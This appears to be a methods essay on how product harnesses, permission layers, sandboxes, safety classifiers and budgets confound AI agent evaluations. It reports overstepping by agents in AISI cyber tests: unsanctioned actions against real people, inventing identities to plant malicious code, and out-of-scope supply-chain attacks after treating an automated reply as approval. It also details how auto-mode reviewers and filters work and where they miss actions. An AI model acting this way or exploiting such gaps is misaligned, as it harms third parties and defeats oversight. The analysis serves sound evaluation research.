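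The transcripts contained some odd behaviour. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by writing a short report to a nonexistent user, with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR wonders whether the model avoids unticking items on its list. Another task limited how many times the agent could query a function. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results, so those queries gave it no information.

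### Earlier trials and newer models

The February result agrees with earlier ones. METR tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement either time.

In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's usual harness and at less than an hour in Codex. A simple harness with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the usual one. METR couldn't run these harnesses on exactly the same tasks, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex around somewhat different workflows. A problem in the set-up could also be part of the explanation, since a drop of more than half is surprising for a model with Codex in its name. OpenAI had assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR didn't verify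 this.

Product harnesses are now among METR's regular options. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a first stage in which staff try a new model on a small development set and choose among ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code, Codex and other harnesses. They then run the main test set, with six attempts per task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, METR reported results from ReAct and no comparison with Codex, although it had OpenAI's setup guide.

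The best comparison using a 2026 model comes from Liu and Han, who ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All three used Anthropic's own interface, so no translation layer could have lowered Claude Code's scores. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs, against 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode in one run each. On 391 easier tasks, Claude Code solved 95.1%, against 93.1% for mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% for OpenCode. That lead of about 2 points isn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and its 90% intervals lie between 0 and 4 points. Scores this high also leave little room for a better harness to improve them.

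DeepSeek's command-line product also gave its own model no clear advantage. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in it on the same 45 hard tasks, and the model solved 21, compared with between 19 and 23 in the other three harnesses earlier.

### Why an interactive product may gain little

Coding products get a lot of their value from the person using them. METR notes that users of Claude Code and Codex often check in on the work, whereas its agents get no human input. GPT-5's offer to commit the changes is helpful if someone can answer yes, but in a test, a message with no tool call ends the attempt, so the agent never does what it offered. Similarly, a user can reject a bad plan before any work starts, but an unattended agent may follow it to the end.

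METR says that people are often sceptical of its results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into these products that they ought to do better. One version of the objection is that METR's tasks don't exercise what the products are good at. METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, and says that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. Its tasks therefore barely test how well a product finds its way around a large codebase or remembers a team's conventions. This is a good reason not to tell a software company that Claude Code is no better than ReAct. It matters less when the aim is to measure how much a model can do alone, since working without a user is part of what is being tested.

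The other possible explanation is that METR's wrappers lowered the products' scores. METR admits that the wrappers are "still rough around the edges". It thinks the agents might do moderately better with extra instructions not to give up early. Some API calls also timed out, though METR doesn't expect this to have mattered much. It finds it plausible that GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model specialised for coding, would use Codex much better than GPT-5 does, but doubts that this would more than double the time horizon. These are METR's guesses about its own test, but there is independent evidence on how much a bad wrapper can lower scores and how much a model can depend on the harness it was trained with.

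### How much an adapter can change

In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), the adapter between harness and benchmark affected scores far more than the choice of harness did. The study tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks taken from real software projects. OpenClaw solved an average of 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full adapter, over three runs each. Liu and Han give 19.1% and 73.4% for the same experiment, presumably from an earlier version of the paper.

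The minimal adapter put OpenClaw in the test container, sent it the task and had the model write its changes as a patch. A patch is a text file that lists the lines to add and remove, and a wrong line number or missing final line break can make it unusable. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test program generated the patch by comparing the files before and after, which reduced the share of unusable patches to below 1.5%.

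The model's underlying ability seems to have been nearly the same with both adapters. With the minimal adapter, about 31% of attempts produced a patch that could be applied, and roughly 60% of those patches solved the task. That isn't far from the 71.2% with the full adapter, although the tasks with usable patches may have been the easier ones.

When Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses with the full adapter and the same model, scores ranged from 62.9% to 73.1%. The choice of harness therefore changed the score by about 10 points, compared with 52 for the choice of adapter. But on a weaker model, Qwen 3.6-flash, scores differed by as much as 24 points between harnesses.

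Adapters can also inflate a score. An adapter usually prepares the copy of the project that the agent works on. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their copies still contained the project's later history, including the real fix. After they removed that history, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

METR probably didn't miss a fault as large as OpenClaw's. It read transcripts from the tasks where the products did worst, and a harness that fails on most tasks because of formatting is easy to spot there. A smaller fault that lowers the score by a few points across many tasks would be much harder to find. One safeguard is to collect the agent's work from the files it leaves behind, as the full adapter does, so that the score doesn't depend on the wording of its last message. Another is to leave the benchmark's own scoring unchanged,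 as *When Agents Fail* (2026) does in a study of four harnesses on six benchmarks, with one shared adapter that reaches each harness through its native interface.

### Models trained for one harness

Training can adapt a model to a particular harness. Thangarajah and colleagues studied four open models that other groups had fine-tuned for coding, which means training an existing model further on examples of coding work. Much of the public data for this fine-tuning comes from a single harness, OpenHands. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the four fine-tuned models and the two original models solved in each of four harnesses.

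| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 8.4 | 44.2 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 26.4 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 15.6 | 26.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The Nebius model, trained on OpenHands data, lost 29 points in mini-SWE-agent. The SWE-Lego model lost 44 points in OpenCode for a different reason. It wrote its tool calls in a format OpenCode couldn't read, so most of its attempts contained no usable action. A tester could fix this format mismatch in the adapter.

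Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes these losses, because the original models' scores vary less from one harness to another. That is true in points but less clear in proportion, since the original Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the Nebius model kept 41%. Fine-tuning also raised scores in every harness, except for the SWE-Lego model in OpenCode. Training with one harness therefore seems to have improved scores in nearly all of them, but most in the one used for training. The comparison is also weaker because the OpenHands scores of all four fine-tuned models come from earlier reports, while the researchers ran the other three harnesses themselves.

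These are small models by current standards, and large commercial ones may adapt better. Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did worse in the harness it was presumably built for. But a tester who runs a specialised model in a single fixed harness can't tell in advance whether it will lose 2 points or 30. It makes sense to run such a model at least once in the harness its developer used for training, and to count the replies the harness couldn't parse.

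### How quickly the product changes

A result for a product harness applies only to the release tested, and new releases are frequent. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted releases of five open-source products in the year to February 2026. OpenCode averaged 18.0 a week, Codex 12.4 and Google's Gemini CLI 10.3. Microsoft's code editor VS Code averaged 0.8. They excluded Claude Code because its source is closed.

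Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than the previous day's version and solved the same share of tasks. The researchers attribute the changes in score to the releases. That looks too strong, because about 12% of outcomes differed between two runs of the same release, and with only 50 tasks some of the movement must be chance.

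Liu and Han found that Claude Code's scores were similarly stable. On the 45 hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its current-version result when run in a release from a year earlier. On this evidence, a new release is more likely to change the cost of a test than its score. However, both studies could have missed an occasional broken release, and a token budget that was generous for one version may be tight for the next. A tester who moves to a new release partway through a project should therefore rerun some of the old tasks before combining the results.

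## Permission prompts, sandboxes and safety filters as confounds

An agent in Claude Code or Codex can fail a task because the product's permission layer stopped it from acting. This layer asks for approval, blocks commands or confines the agent to a sandbox. A simple evaluator-built harness usually has no permission layer and relies on the test container for isolation.

Other safeguards sit behind the API and affect the model in any harness. They include refusals that the developer trained into the model and classifiers that check requests and replies for dangerous content. A tester who replaces Claude Code with a simple loop removes the permission layer but still gets the refusals and classifiers. When a model scores lower in the product, the tester has to find out whether the agent worked less well or the safeguards stopped it more often.

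### Approval prompts that nobody answers

In its Manual mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files freely but asks the user before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with prompts like these "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Evaluators can easily notice a test run that hangs on a prompt, but a denial is harder to spot because the agent carries on, tries something else and may finish with a plausible but incomplete answer.

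The default settings can mislead a tester who wants to measure the product as sold. Interactive sessions of Claude Code now generally start in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, runs started from a script begin in Manual mode. So a tester who runs Claude Code from a script with the default settings generally gets different permissions from a customer who uses it interactively.

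The permission mode can also depend on the model. Auto mode doesn't support Opus 4.5, the model in METR's February comparison, and sessions set to auto mode with an unsupported model start in Manual instead. If a tester selected auto mode to compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.5 in the same release, Opus 4.5 would start in Manual while Opus 5.5 ran in auto mode.

Anthropic provides a mode for isolated containers in which Claude Code acts without asking for approval. A few actions, such as deleting critical system folders, still need approval, and Claude Code denies them in unattended runs. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start in this mode with administrator rights unless it recognises that it is inside a sandbox. Test containers often run with those rights, so a careless set-up could make every attempt fail at startup, though such a failure is hard to mistake for a weak model.

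Users and organisations can also set up blocklists, which forbid particular tools or commands. Claude Code applies these rules in every mode, including the one that skips approval, so a forgotten rule in a settings file can affect a run that the tester believes is unrestricted. The effect is probably small if the agent can do the same thing another way. Otherwise, the agent will probably fail any task that depends on the blocked tool or command.

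### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a running command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex: a sandbox mode that sets what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy that sets when it must ask. Network access is off by default. When Codex runs on the user's own machine, the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder.

The approval policy and the sandbox can combine badly in an unattended run. Under OpenAI's "never" approval policy, Codex doesn't stop for approval, but the sandbox still applies. If the agent needs to download a missing package, it can't ask to go outside the sandbox, as it could under the default policy for sandboxed work, so the download fails. The log then contains an ordinary connection error, which a reader could easily blame on the model.

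A sandbox that blocks network access may lower an agent's score but bring it closer to the agent's real ability, because it also prevents some cheating. This applies whether the product or the tester blocks access. It is a mistake, though, to compare Codex with network access off against another harness with it on and attribute the difference in scores to the harness.

### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's rules first. It then allows most file reads, and most edits in the working folder, without review. Other actions go to a classifier, which by default is Anthropic's Sonnet 5 whichever model the agent uses. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries an alternative. In most sessions, the reason is only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", so the agent has to guess what was wrong.

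The classifier reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results so that hostile text in a file or web page can't manipulate the classifier directly. Removing them causes some odd blocks, such as when the agent gets a folder name from an earlier command's output and then tries to force-delete the folder using a variable. The classifier blocks the deletion because it doesn't have the output that shows which folder the variable refers to.

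How much the classifier affects a score depends on the task. On bug fixing, it may block a hard reset of the repository, which an agent might try after a failed attempt, but the agent can usually undo its edits another way. On AI research tasks, it blocks launching other agents that run without approval or a sandbox, and launching such agents could be the whole assignment. On cyber tasks, the default list of blocked actions includes opening reverse shells, scanning neighbouring machines and reading a host's credentials, which are ordinary steps in a simulated attack. A cyber score from auto mode would therefore depend heavily on the classifier, while a score on ordinary bug fixing might hardly change.

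Auto mode is also stricter in an unattended run than with a user present. In an interactive session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. An unattended run normally has nobody to ask, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. If the classifier labels a network address unsafe, the label lasts for one turn in an interactive session but for the rest of the run in an unattended one. A mistaken label early in a ten-hour task could therefore cut the agent off from an address it needs for the remaining hours.

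Claude Code also denies an action when its classifier returns no verdict, either because a separate safety check refused the classifier's own request or because the classifier's response was unreadable. It doesn't show the usual notification for these denials or add them to the list of recent denials, so a tester who counts only the listed ones will miss them. They seem more likely in a cyber test, where the material sent to the classifier may itself look dangerous.

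Three more features can catch a tester out:

- On entering auto mode, Claude Code drops very broad permissions, such as one that allows every shell command. A tester who approved everything in advance may find that the classifier reviews it anyway.
- The classifier enforces limits written in the conversation. If the task prompt forbids touching a certain system, the classifier blocks such actions, but compaction can delete the message containing the limit, so the rule may disappear partway through a long run.
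- Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping for questions. This could raise an unattended score, since GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended METR's runs by offering to do more. Switching to auto mode changes the instructions as well as the permissions.

Codex has a similar reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides whether to approve requests to cross the sandbox boundary, while the main agent stays under the same file and network limits. The reviewer works only when the approval policy allows requests, so it does nothing when the policy is set to "never". Two unattended runs of Codex can therefore differ a lot depending on this setting.

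The rules also change from release to release. Anthropic's documentation lists new categories of blocked action in at least seven releases between 2.1.195 and 2.1.261. The studies of successive releases in the previous section found little lasting change in scores, but they used bug-fixing tasks. Their results are weak evidence about security tasks, which the new blocks are more likely to affect.

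### Safeguards behind the API

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection among its protections against cyber abuse. A trained refusal is part of the model's own behaviour and normally appears as a reply that declines the task. A classifier is separate from the model and can stop a request the model would have carried out. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Offline detection happens too late to affect the current attempt, but it could affect later ones if the developer restricts the account.

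These filters also stop legitimate work. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, investigated an attack on its own systems in July 2026, it ran into guardrails on American frontier models. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with openly available weights. A benchmark of defensive security tasks could have the same problem, and the open model might rank first because the others refused the tasks.

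Refusals can also change between versions of a model. According to a system card passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests for GPT-6.2 after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra through the public API would mix any gain in ability with the effect of this adjustment.

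Instead of refusing a request, a system can pass it to a weaker model. This is called fallback. Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes model rankings, labels one of its Claude Opus 5.5 entries "max with fallback". Readers can tell from the label that some answers may have come from another model, but not how many.

Suppose the fallback model takes over a share q of the tasks from start to finish. If those tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, the score is

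score = (1 − q) × strong + q × weak

where "strong" and "weak" are the two models' own success rates. With a strong model at 80%, a weak one at 50% and a fifth of the tasks diverted, the score is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74%. If the system refused those tasks instead, and the tester counted refusals as failures, the score would be 64%. Fallback therefore makes the strong model look 6 points worse than it is, but 10 points better than refusals would. In agent work, the switch may also happen halfway through a task, and the formula no longer applies. If the system announces each switch, the tester can count them. If it doesn't, the log looks normal and the strong model just seems less capable on some subjects.

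Two testers using the same model name and harness can also get different scores if their accounts have different safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, can disable some developers' filters as a trusted testing partner. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's statement that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help, and that wider access requires extra vetting.

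| Safeguard | Location | Trace in the log | Usual effect on the measured ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Harness | A denied call, or a run that hangs | Lowers it |
| Blocklist | Harness | A denied call, whatever the permission mode | Lowers it, often slightly |
| Sandbox | Harness | Ordinary errors about files or connections | Lowers it, but can prevent cheating |
| Automatic reviewer | Harness, calling a second model | A short fixed message, or no notification | Lowers it, most on security tasks |
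| Trained refusal | Model | A reply that declines the task | Lowers it in every harness |
| Request classifier | Developer's servers | A stop reason or error, or a reply that breaks off | Lowers it in every harness |
| Fallback | Usually the developer's servers | Another model's name if announced, otherwise nothing | Lowers it, though less than a refusal |
| Account restrictions | Developer's servers | Nothing until someone compares accounts | Lowers it for ordinary accounts |

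### Splitting a 19-point drop

A tester can separate the harness's effect on scores from the safeguards' effect by running each harness with the safeguards off and on. Suppose one model attempts each of 100 tasks, some with a security element, once in every configuration. These invented figures show how many tasks it solves.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator-built harness | 71 | 62 |
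| Product harness | 67 | 52 |

An institute with special access and a simple agent loop would report a score of 71, and a customer using the product would get 52. Anyone who saw only those two scores might attribute the whole 19-point gap to the product harness.

With the safeguards off, the score falls from 71 in the simple loop to 67 in the product. Turning the safeguards on in the product lowers it to 52. On this calculation, the harness accounts for 4 points of the 19-point drop and the safeguards for 15.

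The split depends on which change we make first. Turning the safeguards on in the simple loop lowers the score by 71 − 62 = 9 points, and then switching to the product lowers it by another 62 − 52 = 10. The harness difference is now 10 points instead of 4 because the safeguards lower the score more in the product than in the simple loop. Averaging the two orders gives 7 points for the harness and 12 for the safeguards, but the average doesn't explain why the orders disagree. The 4-point difference is the better measure of which harness gets more out of the model, since nothing was blocking the agent in either run.

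The orders disagree here mainly because "safeguards on" means only refusals and filters behind the API in the simple loop, but also includes the permission layer in the product. A fifth run, with the API safeguards on and the product's permission layer off, can separate the two. Suppose this run solves 57 tasks. The API safeguards then lower the product's score by 67 − 57 = 10 points, close to the 9 in the simple loop, and the permission layer lowers it by another 5. The 19 points now consist of 4 for the harness, 10 for the API safeguards and 5 for the permission layer.

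Real results would be noisier. A gap of 4 or 5 tasks out of 100 could easily be chance, so testers need to run each configuration several times. Many testers also can't fill the left-hand column, because only the developer can turn off the classifiers. They can still run the product in an isolated container with its permission layer on and then off, to measure how much of the drop comes from the product.

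### Counting blocked attempts separately

The total of 52 combines attempts that failed through lack of ability with attempts that a safeguard stopped. A better log records for each attempt whether anything blocked the agent and, separately, whether it solved the task. The 100 attempts in the product with all safeguards on might divide like this:

| | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 45 | 23 |
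| At least one action blocked | 7 | 25 |

Seven attempts succeeded despite a block because the agent found another way, so a block doesn't always mean a failure. Another 25 attempts failed after a block, but the block didn't necessarily cause each failure, since the agent would have failed some of those tasks anyway.

Dropping the 32 blocked attempts and scoring the rest can bias the result, because safeguards don't stop tasks at random. If they mostly stop the hardest security tasks, the remaining ones are easier than average and the score is too high. Here, the method gives 45 out of 68, or 66%, which happens to be close to the 67% measured with the safeguards off.

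The table does put limits on the score without safeguards. It would still be 52 if blocks caused none of the 25 failures, and 77 if they caused all of them. This assumes that a block never rescued an attempt, for example by preventing the agent from deleting its own work. A tester who can't turn the safeguards off can report this range, which is more informative than 52 alone.

The separate count also helps compare models. Another model might solve 52 tasks in the same product with nothing blocked. The totals would be equal, but a small change to the permission rules could raise the first model's score by up to 25 points and leave the second's unchanged.

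### What AISI switched off

AISI's tests in 2026 are the clearest public examples of runs with safeguards deliberately reduced. In July it ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks), including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the developers' cyber classifiers were off and the agents had access to the open internet. AISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability under conditions similar to a skilled human attacker's. OpenAI (2026) agrees that such tests measure underlying capability, "not how models ordinarily behave in publicly available deployments".

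"Safeguards off" is a slightly misleading name for this configuration, and "cyber classifiers off" is more precise. AISI describes disabling some of the safety filters, and classifiers are only one of OpenAI's layers. Turning them off doesn't remove refusals trained into the model itself. If a model still declined part of a task, its score would understate its real ability even with every classifier off.

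These runs also showed the risk of testing without the developer's filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public project. AISI says its own configuration choices partly enabled the behaviour, and it is now building monitoring that can block such actions during a run. Those blocks will need to be counted like those from any other safeguard.

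AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour and tested GPT-6 Astra in it before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The attacks were outside the permitted scope, so the figures measure both how often the models misbehaved and whether they could carry out the attack.

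The test harness's automated reply to permission requests may have affected the comparison between Astra and the two older models. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked, so the reply could influence only Astra. A reply of "no" might have lowered Astra's attack rate without changing the other two. Still, Astra occasionally completed the attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, so the reply is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

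AISI notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such behaviour, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often the public Astra would do this. An ordinary customer who gave the public model the same exercise would probably get refusals. A tester who recorded those refusals as failures could report a score near zero, even though the model completed the attack in more than a quarter of AISI's runs.

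AISI's December 2026 results need the same care. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-defended company network with no planted attack route. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models' safeguards were off, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

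Some of the simulated network's protections were off too. Nobody was watching for intruders, and a feature that protects Windows passwords was disabled because it didn't work well on the test machines. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Reducing the models' safeguards helps show their full ability, but weakening the target makes the task easier. The successes are strong evidence that both models can attack this range, but weaker evidence that they can attack defended networks. They also don't measure what someone with an ordinary account could do.

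### When the safeguards belong in the score

Only a few institutes can use a model with its classifiers off, so a score from that configuration describes something that isn't for sale. A test of the shipped product should include the blocked attempts, because customers encounter the same blocks and excluding those attempts would inflate the product's score.

The same reasoning applies to misuse through the public service. AISI itself says, in a passage Mathur quotes, that an attacker has to get past safeguards and monitoring to use the capability a model shows in tests. How much a risk conclusion can rely on these protections is a separate question, partly because safeguards can fail.

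Even a test of the product has to specify which kind of user it represents. A company that runs Claude Code overnight from a script has nobody to approve actions, so an unattended test with the same settings is a good match. A programmer at a keyboard can approve a blocked action and retry it within seconds, so an unattended test will understate what the product can do for that programmer. Approving everything automatically would overstate it if a real user would sometimes refuse. One solution is to write an approval policy before testing and apply it in every run. For example, the policy could allow anything inside the project folder and refuse anything that touches another system.

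Companies also configure the product differently. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that OpenAI restricts its own Codex agents' network access, permitting expected destinations, blocking others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones. A buyer with similar rules would learn more from a test under those rules than from one under the default settings.

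## Setting budgets, network access and cheating rules

A score difference between harnesses can come from conditions the tester set. One harness may get more turns than another, or the agent may be able to look up the answer online. Such conditions may explain part of the result in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026). Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark, with a 15-minute limit on every attempt.

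| Harness | Turn cap | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 40 | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 40 | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | None | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The token columns show the tokens used per solved task, including tokens from failed attempts. With the same model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points, while token use differs by a factor of about 40.

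The 8-point gap between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax M2.5 amounts to four tasks. Eight of Goose's attempts failed at the 40-turn cap, while OpenCode had no cap because the test software offered no way to set one. If half of those eight attempts would have succeeded with more turns, the gap would disappear. That may be optimistic, since most of the OpenCode attempts that ran past 40 turns failed. Vats and Golev argue that a harness's budget controls are part of what they are studying, but they chose the 40-turn cap themselves. The gap is 10 points by the solved counts in their breakdown of failures, which differ slightly from their pass rates.

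The 40-fold difference in tokens is harder to believe, and part of it seems likely to come from how the tokens were counted. Goose's total works out to only 500 to 750 tokens a turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. Even mini-SWE-agent's short instructions come to about 800 tokens. A count as low as Goose's can't include the history that a harness normally resends every turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's figure from a single total that the harness reports, without a split into input and output, though they consider the ratio robust to this.

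They also cite two results from the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes as hand-crafted and human-verified. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness with 256.9 million input tokens and 57.8% in another with 3.9 million, so the lower score came with about 65 times the input. This is good evidence that using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better score, but the ratio has the same problem as Goose's, because the smaller figure may leave out cached input. Spread over 89 tasks, it comes to about 44,000 tokens a task, which an agent that re-sends its history would use up in roughly ten steps.

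### Equal tokens, equal cost and equal time

A tester who wants to give two harnesses the same budget has to decide what to equalise. Tokens are the usual choice, but most input tokens in agent work are repeats. If a harness sends p tokens of fixed instructions with every call, and each step adds d tokens to the history, then over n steps the model reads about

total input = n·p + d·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it soon outweighs the instructions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on hard bug fixes, Liu and Han measured 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's fixed text is many times longer, but with their figures for p and d, the formula gives it roughly 8.7 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent 10.4 million, so a cap on total tokens would have stopped mini-SWE-agent first.

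Two attempts that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because vendors discount repeated, or cached, input. Liu and Han report that a cached token costs 0.287 times the normal input price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.033 times for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If an attempt reads 2 million tokens, 95% of them cached, the input costs as much as 645,000 uncached tokens on GLM-5.3-Flash and 163,000 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A harness can also lose the discount by dropping old messages, as in Lencevicius's synthetic test. To account for caching, Epoch AI sets two limits on SWE-bench Verified, 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached ones. It rarely sees a model reach either limit unless the model gets stuck in a loop.

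A third way to compare harnesses is to give them equal time, but the results then depend partly on the server. When Liu and Han ran the Qwen models on their own machines, each Claude Code step took about twice as long as usual because of how its requests interacted with the server's cache, so they gave it a longer time limit. In one set of runs, Claude Code had ten hours per attempt and OpenCode had 96 minutes. When Liu and Han reran OpenCode with the ten-hour limit, the number of attempts stopped by the clock fell from 12 to none, but the number solved rose only from 31 to 32 out of 89. The rerun was needed to show that the shorter limit hadn't caused OpenCode's low score.

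A tight budget mostly favors agents that use fewer tokens. Liu and Han showed this by rescoring finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 bug-fixing tasks, counting an attempt as failed if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens.

| Harness | Typical output per attempt | Solved, no extra limit | Solved within 7,900 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6,400 | 82.7% | 53.5% |
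| OpenCode | 7,300 | 82.9% | 49.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 9,900 | 82.7% | 33.7% |

A tie becomes a 20-point lead for Claude Code, and the harnesses now rank by how much each one writes. The rescoring slightly exaggerates the effect, because an agent that knew about the limit might have worked faster. A buyer with a fixed monthly bill may want a comparison at equal cost, and a developer waiting for an answer may want one at equal time. A test of the most a model can do should have a budget large enough that it rarely stops an attempt.

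### Attempts, feedback and reasoning effort

The number of answers an agent may submit also affects its score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17 points on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the harness told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. These figures are generous because a correct submission counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

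A harness that ends the attempt at the first answer will look worse than one that tells the agent whether its answer is correct and lets it continue. Claude Code and Codex risk this disadvantage because any message without a tool call ends the attempt.

A tester can also split one budget into several shorter attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. At the same total number of tokens, replacing one long attempt with ten short ones raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, the average rose only from 67% to 70%. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, presumably because each attempt ended too soon.

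Reasoning effort is easy to overlook because the harness may set it. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Code's requests to the Qwen models specified extra-high effort, while OpenCode's specified no level. The difference had no effect because the server ignored the setting, as Liu and Han confirmed with a test prompt. On a server that applied it, Claude Code would have had an advantage unrelated to its tools or prompts.

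The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han switched reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and gained 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. With 45 tasks and two runs per setting, the gains could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the loss is only moderately convincing. Still, before comparing scores, a tester should make sure every harness sends the same effort setting.

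### Plotting score against tokens

The best check on a budget is a curve of score against tokens used. For each attempt, the tester records how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached a correct answer. The height of the curve at t tokens is

S(t) = attempts solved within t tokens / all attempts

Unsolved attempts stay in the denominator, and the token axis is logarithmic. One set of long runs gives the whole curve. The low end of the curve is approximate if the harness shows the agent its remaining budget, because an agent with 1 million tokens left out of 10 million may behave differently from one that started with 1 million.

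Limits on turns or time can also be expressed in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens their own agents had used by the time a published limit would have stopped them. A 3.3-hour limit on Terminal-Bench 2.0 came to about 7.3 million tokens, and a 250-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million.

To judge whether the curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

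g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

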